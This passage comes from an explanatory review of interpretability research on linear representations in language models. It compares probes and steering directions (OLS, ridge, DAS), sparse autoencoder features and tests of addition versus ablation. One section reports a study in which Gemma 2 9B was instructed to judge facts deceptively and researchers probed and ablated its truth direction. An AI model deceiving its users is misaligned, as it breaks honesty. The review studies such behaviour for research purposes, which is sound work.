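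*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that gradient descent favours solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal in the ordinary sense, so real models may have roughly this geometry. But near-orthogonality is weak evidence that a model's geometry reflects the independence of concepts, because even random vectors are nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of the geometry that Park and colleagues reported, found the same orthogonality almost everywhere, including where the theory predicts none.

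A later paper from the same group explains why a fixed vector may steer unevenly even when a probe reads perfectly. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, look for the smallest change in KL that raises a probe's score by a given amount. For a probe β, each small step Δh solves

Cov(γ | h) Δh = εβ

where ε sets the size of the step and the covariance weights each word by its current probability. This is the rule G⁻¹∇s from earlier, applied at the last layer. The covariance depends on the text, so the best step changes direction from one prompt to the next. In Gemma 3 4B, steering this way moved less probability to unrelated words than adding the probe vector did. The paper also notes a limit of the 2023 theory, which fixes the odds within pairs of words but not their probabilities, since other words' logits can change too.

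Both theories cover only the last layer, but most steering experiments edit middle layers. Lee and colleagues say that experiments also tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

### Directions that read well and steer badly

The best probe is usually not the best steering direction at a fixed side effect, as Sadeghi and Becker found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied an extreme case. They compared three ways of finding a direction or small subspace for the same quantity:

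- ordinary least squares (OLS), which fits the linear probe with the smallest squared error;
- ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on large weights;
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction directly on the results of interventions.

One test used a small transformer that predicts symbols from a process with three hidden states, for which the correct output after any edit is known exactly. The other used Llama 2 7B and 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". At layer 8, Emneby and colleagues swapped two people's components along a direction and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the other person's. Errors in the table are mean squared errors.

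| Model | Method | Reading error | Steering error | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small transformer | OLS | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama 2 7B | OLS | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama 2 7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
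| Llama 2 7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The OLS probe read best and steered worst. In Llama, its steering error was the same as with no edit at all.

The cause is the weight that regression gives to each principal direction of the hidden states. With n examples, the weight is

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

and λ is zero for OLS. A direction unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance, and dividing by a tiny variance makes the weight large. Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. An unrelated direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically gets an OLS weight of about 1.1, while a direction with a variance of 1 and a genuine covariance of 0.5 gets only 0.5. With λ = 10,000, the value that steered best in Llama, the weights become 0.00009 and 0.22.

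Testing a probe on new text doesn't always expose the problem. In Llama, the OLS probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones. But in the small transformer, the OLS probe was about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on new sequences and still failed to steer.

The size of each swap reflected how much the hidden states naturally vary along the direction. In Llama, they vary so little along the OLS direction that swaps along it were typically more than 13 times smaller than swaps along the ridge direction. The experiment therefore shows that natural variation along the OLS direction doesn't control the output, but not how the two directions would compare at equal KL. The OLS direction would probably still do badly, since its cosine with the DAS direction is only 0.09. Emneby and colleagues chose λ by its steering results, so a researcher who chose it by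 reading accuracy might miss the ridge direction that works.

### Features that align with a probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) began *Decodability is Not Causality* with a truth direction that affects behaviour. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to judge factual statements deceptively. The direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, and projecting it out at layer 20 flipped 18.1% of the model's True/False answers.

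They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden state into 16,384 features. They ranked the features twice, once by alignment with the truth direction and once by how sensitive the True/False answer was to each feature. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. The table shows the results of removing different sets of 16 features.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
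| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Ranked high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The best-aligned features moved the probe's score three times as far as the features high on both lists, but flipped half as many answers. Alignment measures how much the probe's score would change if the feature increased by one unit, whereas removing a feature subtracts only the amount present. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5. Ranking features by alignment therefore suits addition better than ablation, even for predicting the probe's score.

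Part of the difference in behaviour may come from the size of the edits. Removing the features high on both lists caused a KL divergence of 0.11 nats, compared with 0.05 for removing the best-aligned ones. If flips grew with the square root of KL, this difference alone would produce about 1.5 times as many flips, and the measured ratio was 2.0.

The edits also did not make the model honest. Removing the features that were high on both lists flipped 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from True to False, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues still saw a clear effect when they removed the whole truth direction, so their results are evidence against judging a feature by its alignment with a probe, but not against a linear representation of truth in this model.

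### Steering vectors that don't match concept features

Shukla (2026), in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, examined whether steering vectors contain the representations of the concepts they are meant to steer. If they do, a sparse autoencoder should find the matching feature in each vector. Shukla tested 950 concepts with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma 2 2B. For every method and layer, the matching feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, which is not significantly better than chance. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour most, but they were nearly orthogonal to the concept features.

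This orthogonality is strong evidence against assuming that a successful steering vector contains the concept's feature, but weaker evidence against the writing claim, because the vectors did change behaviour. A writing direction needn't resemble a reading direction, and the orthogonality was measured in ordinary angles. The autoencoder may also have split a concept over several features or have no good feature for it. Adding the matching feature itself at equal KL would help distinguish these explanations.

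*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found a similar mismatch with function vectors, the averaged task vectors described earlier. Nadaf used the logit lens to try to read the correct answer from intermediate layers. Across 12 tasks and six models, the vector often steered the model when the lens couldn't read the answer, but the reverse happened in only three of 72 cases. However, the logit lens tests for the answer word, and the paper concludes that function vectors carry instructions for computing the answer. A probe trained to identify the task might still have succeeded where the lens failed.

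A probe can also detect a property that steering fails to control. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe could predict whether an answer would be correct, but none of seven ways of choosing a steering direction consistently raised success on new questions. The tests were small, and one had only 12 tasks.

### What a difference between the operators would refute

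Suppose a model satisfies all five claims and the log-odds of a behaviour are kz + b, where z is the component u·h. Addition changes the log-odds by kα on every prompt, and ablation changes them by −kz, so their effects differ whenever z varies between prompts.

The earlier worked example, with log-odds of z − 2, is perfectly linear. At equal KL, ablation had the larger effect on prompts with the feature, but subtraction did over all prompts. Either operator can therefore have the larger effect at equal KL in a perfectly linear model, so a difference alone is not evidence against the hypothesis.

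Because the operators differ only in the coefficient they give each prompt, a better test would record a(h) and the change in log-odds for every prompt and both operators, with each edit made once, at the same layer and token. In a linear model, all the points lie on the line

change in log-odds = k·a(h)

Suppose the log-odds change by k = 1 per unit of z. Ablating the direction in a state with z = 4 lowers the log-odds by 4, and subtracting 4 from a state with z = 6 should do the same. If the subtraction lowers them by only 1, the response depends on the starting point and the scale claim fails for these prompts. Both edits should keep z within its natural range, because a linear rule may hold only there.

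Jalal-Kamali's results for additions allow a rough version of such a test, although they include only average rates. The log-odds of a derail rose by 1.25 between α = −3 and α = 0, but by only 0.41 between 0 and 3 and another 0.41 between 3 and 6. If the log-odds rose in a straight line, these three increases would be equal. With only 50 requests, chance could explain the bend, and averaging over requests with different starting rates can also create one.

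### Patterns that would count against the hypothesis

A change of sign would be more serious than a bend, because no constant k fits both contexts if the same natural-sized shift strengthens a behaviour in one and weakens it in another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found reversals of this kind in Gemma 3 27B, which they describe in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers, including under an instruction to answer everything with its opposite. They then replayed a conversation in which a model discussed its own consciousness.

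The probe still worked for basic science questions, but its scores reversed for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). In a conversation where two copies of a model argued opposite sides, the scores switched back and forth with the side being argued. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. In a separate experiment, steering along a direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The steering edited states before the answer, whereas the probe read them at the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the reversed scores caused the reversed behaviour.

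If a researcher erased a concept at every layer and token until no linear probe could recover it, and the model's output still tracked the concept, that would also count against the linear representation hypothesis. It would suggest that the model carries the concept in non-linear form. Ablating a single direction isn't a strict enough test, because the information often survives elsewhere. Ablating to zero instead of to an ordinary value can also make a linear concept look harder to remove cleanly than it is.

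### How defenders and critics reply

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply to Lampinen and colleagues that the probe has the wrong label. Lee and colleagues recount a good precedent from a model trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for the current player's pieces and the opponent's reached 99%. The model's representation of the board looked non-linear until researchers described the board from the current player's point of view. The direction in Gemma may similarly represent what the character Gemma is playing would affirm. Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, and it would account for the reversals in the two-sided argument.

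Critics can reply that relabelling could explain away any failure of the hypothesis. Successful steering doesn't show that a label is right either. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* used DAS to find a subspace where intervening corrected three models' wrong judgements about arithmetic. On new examples, a probe in that subspace detected the model's own prediction perfectly, but the true answer no better than chance. A new label is therefore convincing only if it predicts something new. If Gemma's direction tracks a character's opinions, it should also reverse when the model changes sides in a conversation about an unrelated topic.

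Defenders can also reasonably reply that the failed probes don't refute the hypothesis, because it requires only that some direction works, and a better one existed in both of Emneby and colleagues' models. Raj's learned directions moved behaviour far more than random ones did at equal KL, which would be hard to explain if directions had no special role. But a claim that some direction works somewhere is nearly as hard to refute as the weak hypothesis. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that researchers fix the model, layer, concept, dataset and acceptable error in advance, and state whether they claim that the model contains the information or uses it.

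Some researchers have begun to study when linear structure appears. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues found linear relations for facts whose terms often occur together in training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. To make a similar prediction about addition and ablation, researchers would specify the layer, tokens, prompts and range of coefficients, and state in advance that the effects of both operators fall on one line.
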